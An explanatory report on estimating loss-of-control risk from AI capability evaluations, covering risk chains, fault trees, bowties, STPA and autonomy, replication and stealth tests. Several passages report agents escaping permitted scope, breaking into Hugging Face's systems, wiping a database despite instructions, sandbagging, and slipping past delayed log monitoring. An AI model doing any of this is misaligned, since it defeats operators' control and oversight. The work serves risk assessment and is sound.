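# Turning AI capability evaluations into estimates of loss-of-control risk

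## What capability scores measure and what a loss-of-control estimate claims

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, government institutes and independent laboratories test these models before and after release. Many of the resulting scores measure ordinary usefulness, such as writing software or answering science questions. Some measure abilities that would matter if a model worked against the people running it, such as acting for long periods without help, doing AI research, breaking into computers and recognising when it is being tested. A loss-of-control estimate instead gives the probability that people lose control of one or more AI systems, over some period and under some conditions of use. It draws on the scores, but also on judgements about what the systems tend to do and how well people could stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety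 Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, calls the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

### The terms

*Loss of control* means a situation in which AI systems act outside effective human control and regaining it is very hard or impossible. Published definitions differ on several points, including whether the loss must be permanent. The phrase is older than the worry about AI. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found road-safety officials using it for a car that rotates away from the path its driver intends, and aviation authorities using it for an aircraft that leaves its flight path. The bar is higher for AI, since a driver who skids on ice often regains control within seconds. A customer-service chatbot that starts insulting people is not a loss of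 control in this sense if its operator can switch it off that afternoon.

The remaining terms are easier to keep apart with one household in mind: a seventeen-year-old, his parents and the family car.

A *precursor capability* is an ability that an AI system would need before it could cause loss of control. The Singapore Consensus lists acting and planning autonomously, evading oversight, persuading people, earning or seizing money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research and development.

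A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when it tries. It is like a driving test, in which the candidate wants to pass and an examiner watches to see whether he can drive.

*Propensity* is the probability that a system able to take a harmful course of action will attempt it when given the opportunity, over a stated period or number of runs. A run is one episode of work, from the instruction to the finish. For the son, propensity is the chance that he takes the car during a weekend when his parents are away and the keys are on the hall table, and his driving test does not measure it.

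*Safeguards* are the monitoring, access limits and other measures meant to stop a system that misbehaves. A locked drawer for the keys is one.

Safety standards define *risk* as a combination of a harm's severity and its likelihood (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). For loss of control, the definition of the event already sets a minimum severity, so the main thing left to estimate is the likelihood.

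### Why a score is not a risk

A capability score might show that a model completes half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses aviation as an example of a risk statement. The US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. This requirement specifies an event, a rate and an amount of exposure. Someone who knows only the programming score doesn't know how many copies of the model are running, what they are working on, for how long, or whose passwords they have.

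The chance of a harmful attempt depends on how often a model is run. If a model attempts something harmful on average once in a million runs, a laboratory that tests it ten thousand times has about a 1% chance of seeing an attempt. A company that runs it a million times a week has about a 63% chance of at least one attempt in any given week (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000). These calculations assume that runs are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model, since whatever triggers an attempt in one copy may trigger attempts in many.

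Murray and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI argue that attempts to quantify AI risk often stop at scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which do not measure the risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly argues that many evaluations report performance figures without connecting them to loss of control.

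Safety test results, like capability scores, do not by themselves give an estimate of loss-of-control risk. If a model breaks a rule in 3 of 100 test cases, taking 3% as the chance that it breaks the rule in use requires an assumption, and so does moving from a broken rule to actual harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats both as assumptions that benchmark makers have to justify. Both depend on how closely the test resembles real use. Ziosi and colleagues list reasons why it often does not: real tasks have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, and most assessments examine one model in isolation, while real deployments may have several systems interacting.

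Ability and propensity also vary separately. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, by putting them under pressure and recording whether they use tools they ought to leave alone. General capability was largely unrelated to safety under pressure, so a rise in a model's ability scores gives no reason to expect its propensity to rise or fall.

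*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the difference between capability and propensity. In the usual statistical model of a test, more ability always raises the chance of success. With a propensity, such as willingness to take risks, success is most likely within a certain range and less likely above or below it. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, so both miss the best option, although both can calculate the averages. Across four such traits, systems with similar capabilities differed predictably in performance because their propensities differed.

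A system's position in the band can also move. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how testers shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any task. A propensity is therefore a property of a model together with its instructions and circumstances. These two papers measure propensity as a position on a scale, but a loss-of-control estimate requires the probability that the model will attempt one particular kind of action, and converting the position into that probability requires further evidence.

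### The chain of four links

A single probability for loss of control is hard to debate. It is easier to debate separate probabilities for the events that could lead to it. Engineers have broken down risks this way since at least 1975, when the US *Reactor Safety Study* split a nuclear accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use that study as a model for AI in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They warn that reactor engineers could largely say in advance how a plant might fail, but nobody can do that for an AI system working in an open-ended setting.

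For loss of control, four things have to happen:

- C: the system has the capability;
- A: it attempts the harmful course;
- F: the safeguards fail;
- N: people do not recover control.

The probability of the event is then a product:

P(loss of control) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(F | C, A) × P(N | C, A, F)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(A | C) is the probability of an attempt given that the system has the capability. All four terms must refer to the same period and the same set of deployments.

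Other papers divide loss of control into similar parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula with three factors: that a capability exists, that somebody or something misuses it, and that harm follows. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses means, motive and opportunity, and *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) separates motive, capability and the evasion of monitoring. The four-link chain has a separate term for recovery because loss of control, by definition, includes the failure to regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on that last link, and distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible.

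The conditions after the bar are easy to overlook, but they determine which evidence bears on each term. P(F | C, A) is the chance that safeguards fail against a system that is capable and is trying to get past them. A monitor that catches 99 in 100 honest mistakes may do much worse against deliberate concealment, so that record is poor evidence for this term. P(A | C) concerns systems that have the capability, so evidence from weaker models bears on it only if propensity stays roughly the same as ability grows.

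Capability evaluations inform P(C) directly but incompletely, because one test usually covers one ability and a route to loss of control needs several together. In August 2026 the Singapore Consensus described experiments on self-copying and resisting shutdown as early evidence about component capabilities, which falls short of showing that systems could cause a full loss of control. Scores can also understate capability. The Singapore Consensus treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst that a model can do, and Delaney and colleagues warn of sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do. Sandbagging depends on propensity, so an assessor who takes a low score at face value is making an assumption about the second term while trying to measure the first.

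Some capability tests also bear on other links. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances in which it is running, and a model that can tell when monitors are watching has a better chance of getting past them. A model's skill at copying itself to other computers would make recovery harder. But no capability evaluation yields P(A | C), because these tests are designed to show what happens when the model does try.

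A low P(C) is enough to make the whole product low, because the other three terms are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. If P(C) is 2%, the chance of loss of control by this route is at most 2%, whatever the system's propensities. This is the inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it lacks a capability that the harm requires. For this argument, a capability score can be nearly sufficient evidence. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments of this type to weaken sooner than any other as models improve.

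Suppose P(C) is 0.5, safeguards fail against a real attempt one time in ten, and people then fail to recover control one time in five. The product of these is 0.01. If the chance of an attempt is one in ten, the estimated risk is one in a thousand; if it is one in a hundred thousand, the estimated risk is one in ten million. Better testing that raised P(C) to 1 would double either estimate, while the two guesses about the chance of an attempt differ by a factor of ten thousand.

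The chain suits cases in which a system acts against the measures meant to control it. It fits poorly when people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, because this can happen without any system attempting anything. The Singapore Consensus also counts this gradual handover as loss of control.

### Two kinds of probability

An insurer pricing a new driver's first year can look up what share of drivers the same age made a claim last year. The probability it uses is a frequency, the share of comparable cases in which the event occurred. Estimating a probability this way requires many cases and agreement about which ones are comparable.

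The other kind is subjective probability, a person's degree of belief expressed as a number, as in setting the odds for a bet. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter argues that practically all probabilities are partly subjective, because they rest on judgements and assumptions. In an example that FlowingData's *Probability does not exist* reproduces, he examines a coin, watches it bounce off a hard surface, and feels more justified in saying 50–50 than he would if "some shady character" produced a coin and gave it a few lazy turns. He would have much better grounds for the same number in the first case. *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, objects that one could say the same of almost any area of mathematics, and that the important thing is to compare a model's predictions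 with reality and correct the model.

Loss of control has no precedent, so there is no observed frequency to compare an estimate with. The absence of past cases is only weak reassurance, because the systems used so far have been less capable than the ones in question. The probability of the whole chain of events leading to loss of control can therefore only be subjective, but frequencies can be measured for some single links. Testers can count how often a model attempts something forbidden in a staged situation, or how often a monitor catches a planted attempt. Applying those frequencies to deployment again requires judgement.

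People who accept all this still disagree about whether to state the risk as a number. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe such figures as speculation that seems more credible because it is expressed in numbers. They are writing about the probability of human extinction or a comparable disaster, but the objection applies to any unprecedented event. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that there is little empirical evidence on AI catastrophe and says that subjective expert assessment may be the best evidence there is, though he wants analysts to express uncertainty in ways besides probabilities. Murray and colleagues defend numbers because people can check them. For example, a forecast that damage will rise tenfold is easier to prove wrong than a forecast that it will rise "significantly".

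The defence is stronger for cyberattack losses, which analysts can add up each year, than for an event that has never happened. For loss of control, the benefit is more modest. Two people who put the chance at one in a thousand and one in ten million can go through the four links and find where they disagree. To avoid false precision where no history exists, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that assessors place a likelihood in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of picking a single value.

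### From scores to an estimate

Developers want such estimates when they decide whether to release a model or put it to work inside the company. Evaluators can use them to see which tests would reduce the uncertainty most. Regulators want something to hold against a limit, and European and Californian rules already ask developers for risk assessments, though Jackson and colleagues find that they leave the method largely undefined. An assessor who starts with scores and wants a probability has these jobs to do:

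1. Define the event and map the ways it could happen.
2. Read the scores for autonomy, AI research and situational awareness as evidence about capability.
3. Get probabilities from experts where no data exist.
4. Combine the estimates into one probability.
5. Estimate whether a capable system would try.
6. Compare the reasoning with the way developers reach verdicts in their own risk reports.
7. Check the estimate against simulated failures and direct forecasts.
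8. Work out how much of the number comes from evidence and how much from assumption.
9. Report the estimate, and decide by it.

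## Defining the event and mapping the ways it could happen

To estimate the probability of an event, an assessor has to define it clearly enough that two people looking back could agree on whether it happened. "Loss of control" alone is too vague. The definition has to specify whose system is involved, which deployments count, what period it covers, how bad the outcome must be, and what would count as regaining control.

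An AI company might let a coding agent work overnight on the company's own software. An assessor could define one event as an internal coding agent starting a copy of itself on an outside server within the next twelve months, and the company failing to shut down every copy within thirty days. Changing any part of this definition would change the probability. Including the agents that customers run would add many more runs, some with weaker safeguards. Shortening thirty days to one would count a slow clean-up as a loss of control. The effect of the forecast period is the easiest to calculate, since a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 36% by 2070.

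### What the published definitions would count

The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research point out that, under this wording, loss of control has arguably already happened. One of their examples is a coding system that wiped a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of scientists, defines loss of control more narrowly, as a system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The database case doesn't meet this definition because people regained control easily.

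*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), defines loss of control as the state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. Suppose the company in the example can't reach the escaped copy, but the firm that rents out the server can shut the server down. The company has then lost control by the institute's definition, but by the International AI Safety Report's definition somebody still has control.

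Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, though containment is still possible. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, which is a US government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation.

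Stix and colleagues arrived at these degrees by reading 130 works. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only twelve of which had enough detail for a damage estimate. The least damaging of the twelve came to about $30 billion, and four ended in extinction. The scheme has two axes, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but they used the same dollar figure for both. In practice it therefore ranks events by cost, and an escaped copy of an AI that did little damage would count as only a deviation, even if nobody could shut it down.

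An assessor asked how likely loss of control is at one company next year might answer 95% if they mean deviation, one in a thousand if they mean bounded loss of control, or one in a million if they mean strict loss of control. These figures are invented, but the spread is realistic when the question doesn't specify the degree of loss of control.

### One event, four maps

Once the assessor has defined the event, they need to find the ways it could happen. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews several engineering methods for doing this and how they might suit AI. The examples below apply these methods to the escaped coding agent, with made-up probabilities.

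A *fault tree* starts from the outcome and works back. For a copy to be running outside after thirty days, three things must be true: an agent tried to copy itself out (say 1% over the year), the copy got out, and the company failed to remove it in time (20%). The copy could get out through a gap in the network filter (5%) or by using a stolen password to an outside account (10%). If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is available is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.145 × 0.20 = 0.00029, about 3 in 10,000.

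The tree also gives the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to produce the outcome. Here there are two, and each combines an attempt and a failed recovery with either a filter gap or a stolen password. Completely closing the filter gap cuts the risk by only about a third, because the password route remains. Halving the chance of an attempt halves the risk, because an attempt appears in both combinations.

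An *event tree* starts from a first event, here the attempt, and branches at each safeguard. Of 1,000 attempts, the filter and the password controls stop 855. Of the 145 copies that get out, the company removes 116 within thirty days, and 29 are still running after that. The 116 are near misses, four for every loss of control, and a company could count near misses long before a loss of control occurred.

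A *bowtie* joins a fault tree and an event tree around one central event. If that event is "a copy is running outside", the fault tree on the left includes the barriers that should prevent the copy from getting out, and the event tree on the right includes the barriers that should limit the damage, such as an alert to staff or a call to the hosting firm. The estimate depends on which event the assessor puts in the middle. Touzet and colleagues use "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent", with recovery as something that may follow. With the invented numbers above, the central event has a probability of 0.145%, while a definition that requires recovery to fail gives a fifth of that.

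All three of these methods look for a part that fails, whereas *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which grew out of MIT computer scientist Nancy Leveson's work, treats safety as a matter of control and feedback. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that lead to them. Second, the analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Third, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe: it might not be given when needed, or it might be given when not needed, at the wrong time, or for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out what would cause each unsafe command.

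In the example, the controllers are the security staff, the command is "stop the agent", and the feedback comes from a monitor that reads each session's log after the session ends. A session lasts an hour, and the agent needs ten minutes to copy itself out. The monitor flags the log and the staff promptly stop the agent, as intended, but by then the copy has been outside for most of an hour.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent internally. They found the same hazard, in which staff give the stop command too late because approval takes time or the warning sits in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the developer from public documents, and both Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing agents' sessions after they end. They decided against fault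 trees, event trees and bowties because these methods trace harm to failing components and need a recognisable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

That complaint is fair, though an analyst can add "the monitor is slower than the agent" to a fault tree after thinking of it, and STPA's questions about timing and duration prompt analysts to consider such cases. However, STPA does not produce probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank the hazards they found, because a ranking would need incident and monitoring data that only developers hold. An analyst who wants a number can use STPA to find entries for the fault trees.

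Carlucci and colleagues also used a method for examining how everyday working practice varies. Exceptions to access rules accumulate, staff delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and the review rules stay the same while the volume of code grows. The same pressures cause all of these changes, and each one weakens control. The fault tree above multiplied the probability of escape by the probability of failed recovery, which assumes the two are independent. If the neglect that lets a copy escape also raises the chance of a failed recovery from 20% to 50%, the risk is about 7 in 10,000 instead of 3.

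*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's book and written by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, extends the control diagram upwards from the company to regulators, courts and the public. Each of them has to observe, understand, decide and act, and a capable AI system could interfere with any of these steps, for instance by forging the logs a company relies on or influencing the politicians who write the rules. On this view, loss of control is usually a series of breaches that make further breaches easier. An assessor who needs a single event can choose a point in that series, but the choice is partly arbitrary.

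### A bowtie with numbers

A study from June 2026 put probabilities on a whole bowtie for loss of human control over advanced AI, at any time up to 2070. On the left are six threats:

- an AI that improves itself in a runaway loop;
- one that accumulates power and resources;
- one that hides its aims until it is strong enough to pursue them;
- one whose values people can no longer correct;
- one that disables its off-switch;
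- people who turn a well-behaved system into a weapon.

Each of the six threats has two or three barriers, for a total of seventeen. They include isolating the system, limiting computing power, adversarial testing, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, kill switches and international agreements. The calculation multiplies the probability of each threat by the probability that each of its barriers fails, then adds up the six results. For example, the AI that hides its aims has a probability of 20%, and its three barriers have failure probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%, so the result for that threat is 2.7%.

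The inputs came from published books, papers, surveys and policy reports, and each had a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. A Monte Carlo simulation repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from their ranges. The median result was 12.8%, with 90% of the runs between 11.3% and 14.4%. Spread evenly over the years to 2070, that is about 0.3% a year.

The simulation added little, since multiplying the most likely input values by hand gives 12.4%. The evidence for the inputs is weak. The study infers an 18% probability for the power-seeking threat from a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of human extinction. It infers the 60% failure rate for isolation partly from role-playing games in which one person plays the AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. According to the study's notes, no source states the figures for many of the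 barriers.

Some of the study's sources are themselves estimates of the final catastrophe, including the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of one in ten for unaligned AI and Joe Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The study reports that its result agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because its inputs included such estimates.

The interval is also misleadingly narrow because the simulation draws 23 inputs independently, so high and low draws largely cancel. But someone who thinks AI systems are hard to align would raise many of the inputs together. The formula gives about 4% with every input at its lowest value and about 30% with every input at its highest. The study's sensitivity test moved one group of inputs at a time, and varying the six threat probabilities produced the widest swing, from 8.2% to 17.9%.

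The estimate also depends on how the event is defined. People who turn an obedient system into a weapon have not lost control of it, and removing that threat lowers the hand calculation from 12.4% to 10.0%. On the right-hand side, the study reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 and presents it as the severity once control is lost. But the formula has already multiplied by the probability of losing control, so the figure is low mostly because the event is unlikely in the model. Dividing by that probability gives about 14, which is off the scale because the calculation adds up six overlapping consequences.

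### Completion, safe stop or escape

The bowtie study covers the whole world over decades, whereas *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) covers a single run of an agent. The agent attempts its task repeatedly until it reaches its retry limit or one of three outcomes ends the run: it completes the task as approved, stops safely (by reporting that the task is impossible or asking a human), or escapes, meaning that one of its actions has an effect outside what the operator allowed. These outcomes compete because whichever comes first rules out the others.

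If the chance of each ending stays the same from one attempt to the next, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

P(escape) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

where e is the chance of escape on each attempt and h is the chance that the run ends in any of the three ways. Suppose a task is impossible, so that the agent can never complete it, and on each attempt the agent escapes with a probability of 1% and stops with a probability of 4%. With a limit of 10 attempts the chance of escape is 8%. With 50 attempts it is 18%, and it never exceeds 20% however long the agent continues. An agent that never stops has a 39% chance of escape in 50 attempts, and given enough attempts it is certain to escape. The retry limit and the willingness to give up therefore belong in the description of the event, alongside the period and the number of deployments.

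Bouke also splits the escape chance into e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits and b is the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. These correspond roughly to the attempt and the failed safeguards in the four-link chain. A well-behaved agent in a poorly secured environment can have the same escape rate as a badly behaved one behind good barriers. Bouke notes that the two factors are not fully separate, because what an agent attempts depends on what its surroundings offer.

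Bouke then reviewed 22 incidents reported between January 2025 and September 2026, all but one of them in tests, evaluations or training. The agent had an effect outside its permitted scope in 20 of them, and in 19 an environment meant to be isolated had an open connection to the internet. According to 13 of the reports, the agent carried on instead of stopping, and five do not mention stopping. One incident was recorded as an escape although the agent, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tried to stop. The command it used to abort the task was misconfigured, and it tried to give up seven more times.

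Six of the incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its limits. In the best-documented one, OpenAI's agents set up an improvised message board during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates from this that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

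We can't calculate an escape rate from the incidents, because nobody has published how many runs took place without an escape, and reports written after an escape seldom describe the failed attempts before it. The coding is also uncertain, since a second reader agreed with the first in only 55% of cases on whether the task was feasible. Bouke looked for better data in 102 published evaluations of agents, but none recorded everything needed to estimate the model's quantities. Only 20 counted safe stops and out-of-scope actions as separate outcomes. The model also ends at the escape and leaves out recovery, so most of the events it counts would be deviations on Apollo Research's scale.

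### The routes nobody listed

These maps contain only the routes that somebody thought of. Analysts of cyberattacks can look for missing routes in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue built from observed break-ins. It divides an attack into 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to final impact, and lists techniques under each. SaferAI built its attack scenarios from this catalogue when it applied its six-step method to cyber risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

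Loss of control has no agreed equivalent of ATT&CK, as Jackson and colleagues found in their workshop with risk-modelling experts. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) proposes one for a particular setting, adapting ATT&CK into a list of the tactics that a rogue AI system might use inside the company that runs it. Such a list has to come largely from imagination because few cases have been observed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, supports borrowing ATT&CK's structure but warns that another standard tool, the Cyber Kill Chain, assumes a fixed sequence of phases that an AI system may not follow. STPA does not guarantee finding every pathway either, and Barrett and colleagues say they know of no method that does.

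A sum over listed routes therefore leaves out the unlisted ones. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe regarded many current risk models as, in effect, lower bounds. A lower bound can help when comparing two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a system is safe enough. If the bowtie study had missed two threats of average size, its hand-calculated 12.4% would become 16.6%. The gradual handover of decisions to AI systems could be one such threat. It is not among the study's six, and Stix and colleagues also set it aside. The sum is a lower bound only if the figures for the listed routes are not too high, and they could be too high when the inputs are as loosely supported as those in the bowtie study.

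An assessor can add an "other" branch, but the tree doesn't help estimate its probability. The four-link chain has less of this problem, because any route on which a system acts against its controls passes through capability, attempt, failed safeguards and failed recovery, even if nobody has described that route. But each of the four probabilities must then cover routes nobody has thought of, and the assessor has less evidence for each probability.

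## Reading autonomy, research and situational-awareness scores as evidence

Once an assessor has mapped the routes to loss of control, three kinds of test help show whether a model has the abilities those routes require. Autonomy tests measure how long and difficult a task the model can complete alone. Research tests measure how much of the work of building AI it can do. Stealth and situational-awareness tests measure whether it can work out how people are monitoring it and evade the monitoring.

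### Autonomy

Autonomy is most often measured by the *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The evaluation nonprofit METR devised the measure and explains its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained computer tasks, and times them. It gives the model the same tasks through a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and keep working step by step. After adjusting the scaffold on a small practice set, METR runs the model six times on each test task, and reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring. METR then fits a curve of success against task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

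A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long a model works unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would, which leaves a company less time to notice an escape attempt. If an escape would take a person 160 hours and an agent works five times as fast, the company has 32 hours to notice.

METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and, after correcting a curve-fitting mistake in early March, estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra had guessed in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview,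 a stronger Anthropic model, and noted that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

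Self-replication tests come closer to the escaped coding agent in the fault tree. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, from 2025, divides the job into obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting them onto other computers, paying for those computers and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time but now several generations old, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models still struggled to pass cloud companies' customer identity checks and to keep a copy running.

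Both kinds of test inform P(C), the probability that the system has the capability. The time horizon is general evidence, because none of METR's tasks is itself a route to loss of control. RepliBench tests parts of only one route.

### AI research

METR's horizon tasks include five from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. The model receives a working solution to a machine-learning problem, a computer with powerful graphics processors and a way to score its progress, and it has to raise the solution's score. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every attempt on one of the five tasks and between 0% and 50% of its attempts on each of the other four. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt on three of those four and 86% on the other.

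Companies have also begun to measure how agents perform on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks given to them by the company's own researchers without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, from March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports 79% success at checking on training runs, but 75% failure at complex coding for the systems that serve models to users.

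The mix of tasks changed over those months, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise. Suppose agents finish 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and never improve. If the easy share of the delegated work grows from 5% to 43%, the overall success rate still doubles from 23% to 46%.

The Rundown AI also reports data on exposure, which test scores don't provide. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. An assessor can use these figures to work out how many runs a forecast period contains.

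METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance likely explains most of the increase. METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

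Research scores help estimate P(C) for the routes in which AI systems build their successors or tamper with safety research. They also show how quickly an estimate goes out of date. If capabilities grow at twice the old rate, an assessment that would have stayed valid for a year stays valid for about six months.

### Stealth and situational awareness

In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers published five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests require a model to reason about its oversight and circumvent it. The situational-awareness tests require it to work out facts about itself, its environment and its deployment, and use them to finish a task. Testers record how often the model succeeds over repeated runs. No leading model at the time reached a concerning level on either set. The researchers proposed using such results to make an inability argument, which is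 that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims).

Those models came before GPT-5, whose time horizon was a little over two hours, so their failures are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. By early 2026, one of Google's Gemini 3 models solved three of the situational-awareness challenges almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently. It was erratic on the others, and the company judged that it was below Google's alert threshold.

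These scores bear mainly on P(F | C, A), the safeguards term. Delaney and colleagues group tests of covert reasoning with programming and research scores under "means", and put monitoring under "opportunity". An assessor who follows this scheme should avoid counting the same stealth score twice, by using it to raise both the capability term and the chance of safeguard failure. Situational awareness also makes behavioural tests less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Assessors should account for this when estimating whether a capable system would try.

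### Ruling out, crossing a line, or setting a value

METR used a score to rule out routes to loss of control when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor for automated AI research and rogue replication (a model copying itself and surviving outside anyone's control). This is an inability argument, because both routes would take far more work than even the top of that range. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the assessment before METR could publish it.

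A developer can instead set a threshold score, for example by committing in advance to tighter isolation for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. This commitment is easy to audit but hard to apply when the interval around the score is wide. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, so that model could be far below the threshold or well above it.

The score can also enter the risk model as a continuous input, so that P(C) rises smoothly with it. Jackson and colleagues compare a proposal of this type, which estimates risk scenario by scenario, with one that uses a network of linked probabilities to set thresholds. A continuous input uses more of the evidence, but someone has to specify how scores convert to probabilities, as experts have done for the hacking benchmark Cybench.

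A test can rule out an ability only while it contains tasks that the model cannot do. Once the best models pass nearly everything in it, the test is *saturated* and gives no useful upper limit on ability. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more and none would take longer than 30. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 60 hours, so nobody could use the suite to show that a month-long job was beyond the model.

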